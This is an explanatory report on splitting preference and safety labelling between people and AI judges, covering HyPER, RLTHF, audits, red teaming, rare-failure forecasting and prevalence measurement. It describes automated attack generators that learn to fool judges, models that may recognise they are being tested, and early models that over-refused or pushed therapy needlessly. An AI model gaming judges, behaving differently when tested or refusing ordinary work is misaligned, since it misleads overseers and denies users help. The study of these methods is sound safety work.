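In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built HyPER on a new dataset, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Each pair has labels from both GPT-4 and crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, so the researchers could assemble any mixture of the two, such as human labels on long prompts and GPT-4's labels on the rest.

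They wanted the mixture of human and AI labels that trains the best reward model, but 10,000 pairs with two possible labellers each give 2^10,000 mixtures, far too many to test. So they trained reward models on some of the mixtures, scored them on RewardBench, and fitted a formula that predicts the score of any other mixture. Miranda's blog post *Hybrid preferences* (2024) describes the formula's inputs as counts, such as how many of the pairs sent to people have a long prompt or two very similar answers. The formula is a quadratic regression, and its squared terms allow for diminishing returns. For example, the first 500 human labels on long prompts might help a lot and the next 500 hardly at all.

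To route a dataset, HyPER generates many candidate mixtures, predicts each one's score without training anything, and picks the mixture with the highest predicted score. People then label the pairs that this mixture assigns to them, and the AI labels the rest. The predictions use only features of the prompts and answers, so a developer can route a new dataset before anyone has labelled it.

Reward models trained on HyPER's chosen mixtures scored 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on human labels alone or AI labels alone. On MultiPref, a mixture with human labels for about 37% of the pairs did better than human labels for all of them. The pattern held on other datasets, including HelpSteer2. The gain in best-of-N tests was 2–3%, which is probably a better guide to the benefit because HyPER chooses its mixtures to maximise the predicted RewardBench score.

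Miranda and colleagues had to buy human labels for all 10,000 pairs before they could learn which of those labels they needed, so a developer saves money only by reusing the formula on new data.

### Why moderate cases gain most from people

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Complexity is the number of goals and constraints in the request, and safety concern is how uncomfortable the request would make someone. Miranda suggests that simple examples may not need a human label, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI.

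Replacing an AI label with a human one helps only if the person is more likely to be right, and difficulty alone doesn't make that so. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared lay people with GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions. Three of them show the pattern:

| Questions | People (majority vote) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
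| Hidden Agenda (spotting deception in conversations) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% |

Sending these people either the first or the last set would have made the labels worse. They scored higher than the AI only on the Hidden Agenda set, by one question out of 60.

Safety concern may affect AI labeling differently from complexity. When a request is openly dangerous, one answer often refuses and the other complies, so an AI judge can tell which is better. For a borderline request, the judge has to decide how much caution people would want, which is harder to infer from general rules.

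"Moderate" difficulty also depends on who labels the prompts. MultiPref's labellers were crowdworkers. A programmer or a doctor could reliably label some prompts that neither the crowdworkers nor GPT-4 could, so the most useful prompts to send to specialists would probably be harder. Better AI judges also make harder prompts the more useful ones to send to people, because the judges can now handle many prompts that were moderately difficult in 2024. A developer would therefore do better to refit the formula for its own labellers than to adopt the finding as a rule.

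### RLTHF: checking the labels that don't fit

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the answers in the same pairs. Each pair's margin is the score of the answer GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the answer it rejected. A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern. A negative margin means the reward model ranks the pair the other way, even though it trained on that label.

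The method keeps the labels with large positive margins. It assumes that those with the most negative margins are wrong and reverses them without human review. It sends people the pairs that come next in the ranking. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and the process repeats. Unlike Skywork AI's retrieval of similar pairs, which started from errors that people had confirmed, RLTHF has to estimate where the errors are.

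Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. The win rates compare models after DPO with the same model before it:

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of RLTHF's reward model | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
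| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat random selection on both datasets, and even beat using human labels for every pair. The "human" labels were those already in the datasets, but the researchers had first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the 20–25% that conflicted with its predictions. This cleaning raised the HH-RLHF win rate for full human labelling from 51.0% to 55.7%. But it also made the labels follow a pattern that a reward model had already learned, which another reward model can probably learn more easily than the judgments of real annotators. The 6–7% figures may therefore be too optimistic.

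Besides selecting pairs for people to label, RLTHF enters each human label in the training data four times and leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels. In a test on HH-RLHF with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, accuracy started at 75.0%. After five rounds it was 87.7% with the full method, but only 75.8% when the researchers dropped the repetition and kept the doubtful labels. Five rounds with no human labels gave 75.7%, so a few thousand corrections can have almost no effect when many more mistakes remain in the data.

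### Google's loop for borderline ads

Google has to recognise ads that break its policies, such as clickbait. The labels here apply to single ads rather than to pairs of answers, but the allocation problem is the same. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels every ad as clickbait or benign.
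2. A program sorts the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same separately for the benign ones.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program finds the closest ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favours those that cover a wider range of ads.
4. The team splits the expert labels at random, using some to retrain the model and the rest to test it.
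5. The retrained model starts the next round. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving.

Suppose the model labels "This trick will slash your heating bill" as clickbait and "Five ways to slash your heating bill" as benign. Either one of the labels is wrong, or the boundary between the two categories runs between these ads. Either way, the model learns something from expert labels on this pair that it wouldn't learn from a label on an obviously harmless ad.

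The loop also finds rare cases. Fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic are clickbait, so a random sample of 400 would contain fewer than four on average. About 40% of the ads in the final expert sets were positive examples.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Experts sometimes disagree about these ads, so Krause and Chang measure agreement rather than accuracy. A plain percentage would be misleading. If 95% of ads are benign, a model that calls every ad benign agrees with the experts 95% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

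κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept their overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. It is also 95% for the model that calls everything benign, so that model's kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If two labellers each mark 40% of ads as clickbait, they agree on 52% by chance (0.4² + 0.6²). A kappa of 0.36 then corresponds to 69% agreement, 0.56 to 79% and 0.8 to 90%.

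Krause and Chang trained two small Gemini models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels for each of two tasks, and compared them with the same models trained through the loop. The table gives kappa with the experts, except for the last row, which gives it between experts:

| | Simpler task | More complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads used for training | 400–450 | 250 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
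| 1.8B model, expert loop | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model, expert loop | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd labels themselves | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved substantially with a few hundred expert labels. The smaller one didn't improve, though it did as well with those labels as with 100,000 from the crowd. It may have been too small to learn the finer distinctions. Krause and Chang also report that larger production models have needed up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality, but give no detailed results for those models.

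The loop may have cut labelling costs by less than it cut the data. Two experts rated each training ad, and the team needed about 250 more ads for testing on the simpler task. If two experts also rated those, the total is at least 1,300 expert judgments. These cost less than 100,000 crowd labels only if an expert judgment costs less than about 77 times as much as a crowd label. That is likely for most kinds of expert, but the saving is much smaller than the title suggests.

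The experiment doesn't show how much selecting the ads helped on its own, because the expert sets differed from the crowd sets in who labelled the ads, which ads they labelled, and how many were positive (about 40% versus 5%). Krause and Chang report no run in which experts labelled random ads or crowdworkers labelled the borderline ones.

They write that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when kappa between experts is above about 0.8. Below that, the model would be learning fine distinctions from labels that contradict one another. The threshold seems to be a rule of thumb, since the more complex task improved with experts at 0.78. But that result is less certain because the team tested on only about 150 ads, and a kappa measured on so few has a standard error of roughly 0.08.

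All the test ads came from the same borderline regions as the training ads, so the results measure how well the models handle confusing ads. They don't measure performance on ordinary traffic or on ads far from the model's decision boundaries.

### Confident mistakes stay out of sight

If the model wrongly labels an ad benign and all similar ads are also labelled benign, the ad has no near neighbour with the opposite label and never reaches an expert. A new style of clickbait could go unnoticed this way. RLTHF has the same weakness, because the reward model learns any mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. The wrong labels then have large positive margins, so the method treats them as correct. HyPER is less exposed because it can send people prompts on which the AI is confident, but only if its formula has learned that human labels help on that kind of prompt.

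*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), had an AI model check 1,918 factual sentences 50 times each and used the share of runs that agreed as the model's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. On the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which still left 10.7% of sentences judged incorrectly.

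The AI made about 236 errors, and 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 were among the sentences where the AI was more confident. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, accuracy would have been 93.5%.

On other tasks, the AI's confidence has been much worse at identifying its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected human and AI judgments on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans and deceptive conversations. People were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of them, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and labellers, even the best routing rule for each averaged 0.3 points below using only people or only the AI, whichever was better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from routing, and on their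 deception tasks the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Routing by disagreement between two AI judges doesn't solve this, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so disagreement may become a less reliable sign of a bad label as judges improve.

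A preference label usually has only two possible values, so two judges who are both wrong about a pair agree with each other. Suppose each judge independently mislabels 10% of pairs. Both are then wrong on 1% of pairs, and sending disagreements to people catches 90% of the first judge's errors. If the second judge instead repeats half of the first judge's errors, both are wrong on 5% of pairs, and sending disagreements to people catches only half of the first judge's errors.

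The overlap is larger still among confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of those made by Decider, a similar model from Perplexity. For Decider, independent mistakes would have matched 48% of the time. More expensive models from the same vendors still repeated 95% of Jev's and 80% of Decider's. Some of these "errors" are debatable, though. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about.

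### What a random audit would add

Having people label a random sample of the cases left to the AI would show how often its confident labels are wrong. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 7.6% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. A random audit of 200 of those would have found about 15 errors and estimated the error rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. Developers can't estimate this rate from the 280 sentences routed to people, because the AI was wrong on 39.5% of them.

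The same sample can correct an average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse an estimator that subtracts the judge's average error on the audited items from its result on the rest:

corrected rate = AI rate − average of (AI label − human label) in the audit

Suppose an AI judge picks a new model as the winner in 60% of 100,000 comparisons. People label another 500 comparisons drawn at random from the same pool. On those 500, the judge picks the new model 61% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. Subtracting the 6-point difference from 60% gives a corrected win rate of 54%. This correction is right on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the comparisons people label are chosen at random. If people label only difficult pairs, the correction will reflect the judge's errors on those pairs and distort the total.

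A small audit can miss a substantial error rate. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* describes a 2026 project on clinical trial documents in which experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest AI confidence and 24 random others. They confirmed the AI's answer on all 24 random items, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 random items with no errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for its correction method, because with very few human labels, such methods can do worse than using those labels alone.

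*AudioProcessBench* (2026) combines routing with a larger audit. Two AI models marked errors in reasoning about audio recordings. People reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed and a random 200 on which they agreed. In the random sample, two reviewers agreed with each other about where the errors were more than 95% of the time. This shows that the cases were clear to people, but a developer also needs to know how often the reviewers agreed with the AI labels.

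Auditors should probably judge each case before they see the AI's verdict. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, groups of three people working without the model's help were right on 36.7% of the questions that the model got wrong. Groups that saw the model's three leading answers were right on 20.6% of them. An audit that showed people the AI's answers first would miss many of the mistakes it was meant to find.

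An audit measures errors but doesn't correct labels outside the sample. To correct those, the developer has to work out what the mistakes have in common and send similar cases to people. New kinds of content can bring new mistakes, which is a reason to keep auditing after release, as Pinterest does with random validation in production.

An audit of a random sample will include few rare failures, so a developer who wants to study them has to search for them.

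## Red teaming: labelling failures that ordinary traffic rarely shows

Red teaming is a deliberate search for rare failures, in which people or models write prompts meant to make a model misbehave. The labelling can stay the same, because a crowdworker or AI judge who compares answers to cooking questions can also compare answers to a dangerous request. Red teaming changes the prompt pool, so that requests that might appear once in several thousand conversations make up a large part of the labelled data. The developer decides what share they make up, and in one well-documented early project that share went from half to zero.

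### Anthropic's two collections

Anthropic collected comparisons for its early assistants through two nearly identical interfaces, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. The work had three phases, each with better models writing the answers:

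| Models that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons | Red-team share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Same assistant, showing the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |

Red-team comparisons made up 27% of the total over all three phases. Safety prompts made up about 10% of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs three years later, though the two categories don't match exactly. One likely reason for the drop at Anthropic is that some early models had become too cautious, and more red-team data would probably have made that worse.

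Anthropic first replaced human labels with AI labels for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), it trained the starting model on human labels about helpfulness only, and used AI feedback to make it harmless.

### What 324 attackers covered

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Showing two answers doubled the chance of catching a bad one, and the worker's choice also provided a preference label. Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

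Most of the red teamers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack and roughly $4.30 to $5.40 per successful attack. The cheapest AI judge can now label 10,000 random prompts for about 70 cents, less than the price of one attack. Cheap labels have therefore weakened the argument that red teaming is a less expensive way to find failures than searching ordinary traffic, at least for failures that a cheap judge can recognise. A better argument for red teaming is that developers want to find dangerous failures before release, when there is no traffic to search.

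The success rate depends on who is judging. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, and agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale. Kappa rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Red teaming data also reflects what the attackers think of trying, rather than what ordinary users ask. About 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks. The main platform paid by the task, and some workers saved time by reusing one sentence and swapping a few words. In the reviewed sample, discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, while some serious harms, such as self-harm, terrorism and child abuse, were still much less common.

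Some kinds of attack were missing from the red-team dataset. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, even though they had trained partly on Python code. In informal testing, Anthropic's own staff found a whole class of successful attacks that didn't appear in the dataset. Other attacks asked for knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether the workers knew enough to judge the answers.

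### Finding rare messages in real traffic

A developer with plenty of traffic can search it for rare material instead of asking people to write examples. OpenAI did this in 2022 to train a classifier that flags undesired content, such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

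In each round, the current classifier scored a large random sample of traffic. People then labelled a mixture of random messages, messages with high scores, and messages with scores near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. The random messages kept part of the training data close to real traffic. OpenAI also weighted groups of messages by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times as large as another got ten times the weight. This is a compromise between weighting groups by size and weighting them equally.

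To test the selection, Markov and colleagues trained one classifier on selected messages and another on random ones. Both started from the same 6,000 examples and went through three rounds, each adding about 2,000 labels from a pool of 500,000 messages:

| Content | Share of random messages | Share of selected messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
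| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Nothing undesired | 96.57% | 59.54% | 0.6 |

The classifier trained on selected messages improved more in every category. The ratios for the rarest content are rough, however, because three rounds of random selection give about 6,000 labels, and 0.03% of those is about two messages.

This kind of search uses a classifier's judgments to decide which messages people label. The classifier scored 250 messages for every one that a person labelled. But it could only bring up content that it scored as a likely or uncertain match for a category. Some categories had no examples to start from, so OpenAI had GPT-3 write the first ones.

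Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, and labelled each cheaply, according to what they had asked GPT-3 to write. Adding these to the training data made the classifier worse. They suspect that the noise hurt performance because the classifier already had plenty of good labels, since earlier studies that found a benefit had started with very few.

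### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Automated red teaming replaces the human attacker with a model. A generator writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer for harm. The developer can run this loop as it stands or use the judge's scores to train the generator by reinforcement learning.

Training makes the generator much more successful but also repetitive. Suppose it has found one prompt that works 95% of the time and 50 others that each work 40% of the time. It earns the highest average score by writing the first prompt every time. The developer then gets thousands of successful attacks that all reveal the same failure, so labelling more of them adds almost nothing.

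At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Their diversity scores show how far apart the attacks are when a model represents their text as lists of numbers. A score of zero means that the attacks are all alike. The style score leaves out differences in topic:

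| How the generator worked | Successful attacks | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with an earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained with a specific goal and example for each attack | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from its earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
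| Also rewarded for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last three rows are their own methods. They first had a language model turn each of 5,000 red-team prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data into a specific goal, with a question for the judge about whether the answer met it. This stopped the generator from choosing its own favourite target. They then had the generator make several attempts at each goal, with a reward for novelty:

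1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

For the style version, the researchers removed the part of each attack's representation that reflected its goal, so the generator received no reward for reusing a formula on a new topic.

They multiplied the rewards for success and novelty, because a generator can earn a high sum from one reward alone. For example, a near-copy that scores 0.95 for success and 0.05 for novelty earns about 0.05, while a fresh attempt that scores 0.5 on both earns 0.25. They also penalised long attacks, because the generator could otherwise raise its novelty score by adding irrelevant text.

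These methods kept most of the success and recovered much of the variety, but the table counts an attack as successful if a general moderation classifier flags the answer, even if the answer misses the attack's specific goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answer met that goal, success fell to 15% for the generator with goals and examples, and to 3% for the two that also had a novelty reward. Half of the success reward came from the general classifier, and the generators had mostly learned to earn that half. A developer who needs examples of 50 particular harms could get varied prompts that elicit only a few of them.

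This problem didn't arise in a second task, where the question about the specific goal was the only measure of success. Attacks succeeded 32% to 42% of the time with training and 2% without, though results varied a lot between training runs. A generator can always succeed by fooling the judge instead of the target. Beutel and colleagues saw anecdotal signs that narrower questions make the judge harder to fool, but they call this an open problem.

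Quality-diversity search enforces variety instead of rewarding it. The developer sets up a grid, for example with ten kinds of harm and ten styles of request, and keeps only the best attack found for each of the 100 cells. Another success in a filled cell counts only if it beats the attack already there, so the search has to move to other cells. However, someone must choose the grid's categories, and the search has no cell for a harm they leave out.

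*DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that earlier work started the search from attacks in Anthropic's human-written data, which Beutel and colleagues also used for their goals. Automated methods can therefore inherit the blind spots of the crowdworkers who wrote that data. *DiveR-CT* favours reinforcement learning because it can start without existing attacks, but also reports that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from earlier ones works at first and becomes less effective as training continues.

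### Auditing tools and test volumes in 2025 and 2026

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses the same loop without training the generator. Researchers write short seed instructions that each describe a situation to test. An auditor model talks to the target over many turns, inventing users and tools as needed, and a judge scores the transcript on scales such as deception and sycophancy. The first release came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170 seeds.

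The reference page *Petri* gives a higher figure, 362 seed scenarios, for Petri 2.0 and describes it as a smaller, public version of Anthropic's internal audit. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, three models from different companies scored each transcript.

A developer can use a fixed list of seeds to give every scenario the same number of tests, however rarely it occurs in traffic. The list avoids the repetition of a trained generator, but it covers only what its writers thought of. Anthropic has now integrated Petri with Bloom, its tool for studying a single behaviour in more depth. A developer can use Petri to look for problems across many scenarios and Bloom to study the worst of them.

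OpenAI combines targeted tests with large samples of ordinary work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it retested attacks that had worked before and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. It also simulated more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

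A random sample of 54,000 tasks can miss a rare failure. If a behaviour never appears in the sample, its true rate is probably below one in 18,000, which could still mean 55 failures in a day of one million tasks.

OpenAI also has a method called LASER for choosing which conversations to evaluate, which it describes as a combination of simple classifiers and reasoning models that identifies high-value data. LASER resembles OpenAI's 2022 moderation work in principle. In that work, a cheap model searched widely and a more expensive labeller looked closely at what it found.

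A developer can also monitor everything a model does instead of a sample. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic, in which probes that read a model's activations come first, followed by AI reviewers and investigators, then people who respond. For customers' use of Astra, OpenAI monitors all activity that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". With full coverage, every rare case reaches a monitor, though the monitor may still fail to detect it.

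### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly look safe after a single try. The researchers therefore measure the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt, even when none has appeared.

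A larger set of prompts is likely to include a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the probability for the worst prompt often grows in a regular way. If p is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches, then

−log p = C / n^k

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then use the formula for larger values of n.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-worst has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst has a one-in-10,000 chance. Going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 has cut the number of zeros from six to four, or by a third. The formula assumes that every further tenfold increase cuts the exponent by a third again:

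| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including some with as few as 100 prompts, 72% were.

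A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50. The method still did better than fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also gave fewer underestimates of the danger (34% of the time, against 72%), which can give a developer false confidence.

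Small risks can add up across many prompts even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A developer who looks only for prompts that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues took a shortcut and calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, they generated at least 100 answers to each prompt and had a program check them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. With 10,000 prompts, this takes at least a million checks, which would cost at least $1 million at $1 each. Cheap labels therefore let developers label many answers to the same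 prompt, as well as label more prompts.

Forecasts can also help divide a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues considered a cheap generator and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The developer tries a few prompts from each, forecasts how both would do with the whole budget, and spends the rest on the one with the higher forecast. This method made the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the generator that won more often. Where the two generators differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. In one example, the expensive generator improved faster with each extra prompt, but the cheap one was the better choice because the budget covered ten times as many of its prompts.

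The main assumption behind these forecasts is that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive after release. The simulated attackers never changed their approach in response to the model, whereas real attackers do. The ten highest probabilities can also be unrepresentative by chance. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set contained, but popular models receive billions. They expect the method to extend that far, though checking this would be expensive. Developers also have to name a behaviour before they can forecast it.

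### When a model refuses too much

Training on many dangerous requests can make a model worse at answering harmless ones. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. Some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

They blame the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of prompt. A model can score very well on red-team prompts by learning to recognize harmful requests and reply that it can't answer. Being helpful takes much more skill, so the models had been pushed too far on harmlessness while they still had a lot to learn about helpfulness. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

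A small rise in refusals can affect many people because most prompts are ordinary. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and safety training cuts harmful answers to those prompts from 20% to 2% but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of ordinary prompts. Per million prompts, the training prevents 180 harmful answers and causes 9,990 needless refusals. This may be a good trade if the harmful answers would help someone make a weapon, and a poor one if they would only be rude.

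Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Larger reward models were also less affected by the proportions of the two kinds of data. The researchers criticised their own labels because workers always chose the more harmful answer and continued the conversation from it. Models could learn from the data what to avoid, but it contained few examples of a good reply later in such a conversation. They recommend asking workers to choose the best answer instead, so that a model can learn to explain why it won't help, or even to talk the user out of the plan.

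An early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier had a similar fault. It flagged "black women" as hateful with high confidence, because such words appeared mostly in hateful messages in its training data. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples that paired an unkind sentence about a group of people with the same sentence about an object, such as a blanket. The classifier's score for detecting hateful content, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.42 to 0.55. NVIDIA applied the same remedy to a judge by including harmless requests, with the refusal marked as the worse answer, in its safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano.

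These cases are a stronger argument against collecting only dangerous prompts than against targeting them. A model also needs harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones to learn where the boundary lies. Random traffic contains few of these, so a developer also has to find or write them, which adds to the cost of red teaming.

### Failures nobody thought to look for

Red teaming can miss failures that no attacker thought of and no seed or grid covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that had gone through the company's existing tests. When staff began using it on a limited scale, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and added safeguards, which it reports caught considerably more of the model's misbehaviour and missed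 only low-severity actions.

Ordinary use revealed what targeted tests had missed, but only once the model was doing real work, when a worse failure could have done damage. Limited internal use reduces that risk. Once staff have found a failure, red teaming is a good way to collect more examples of it.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest widening the search from the start by giving attackers a list of known harms and also letting them improvise. Attackers left to themselves neglected whole topics, but a list alone would miss harms too, since many attacks fitted no listed category and reviewers had to file them under "other". The researchers also suggest recruiting specialists, who might think of attacks that crowdworkers would not.

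A more powerful automated search doesn't necessarily help. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising a prompt to produce a failure can find cases too strange to occur in real use, and can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra was more aware of this than earlier models. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. Running more scenarios wouldn't fix this if the model can tell that all of them are artificial. For this reason, Petri 2.0 includes changes that make its scenarios more realistic.

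OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly puts adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. Developers also need the monitoring to learn how often users meet failures. A 35% success rate in red teaming doesn't show this, because attackers choose prompts they expect to work.

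## Pinterest: cheap labels used to count rare violations

Red teaming finds failures but doesn't show how often users encounter them. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses cheap AI labels to estimate how often its users see content that violates its policies. These labels record whether an image or video violates a policy, so they aren't preference labels, but Pinterest has published an unusually clear account of what it did before and after labels became cheap.

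*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so a violation that 100,000 people see counts 100,000 times as much as one that a single person sees.

| | Human review | AI labelling |
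|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 labels | Baseline | About 95% lower |
| Labels in a given time | Baseline | About 100 times as many |
| Wait for labels | Days to weeks | Less than 24 hours |
| How often Pinterest measures | Monthly or quarterly | Daily |

Pinterest could spend more on labelling even though each label costs 95% less. If it used all the extra capacity, it would buy 100 times as many labels at a twentieth of the price, and its bill would be five times higher. The companion paper by Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, reports a saving of more than 30-fold, but it compares AI labelling with the majority vote of three people.

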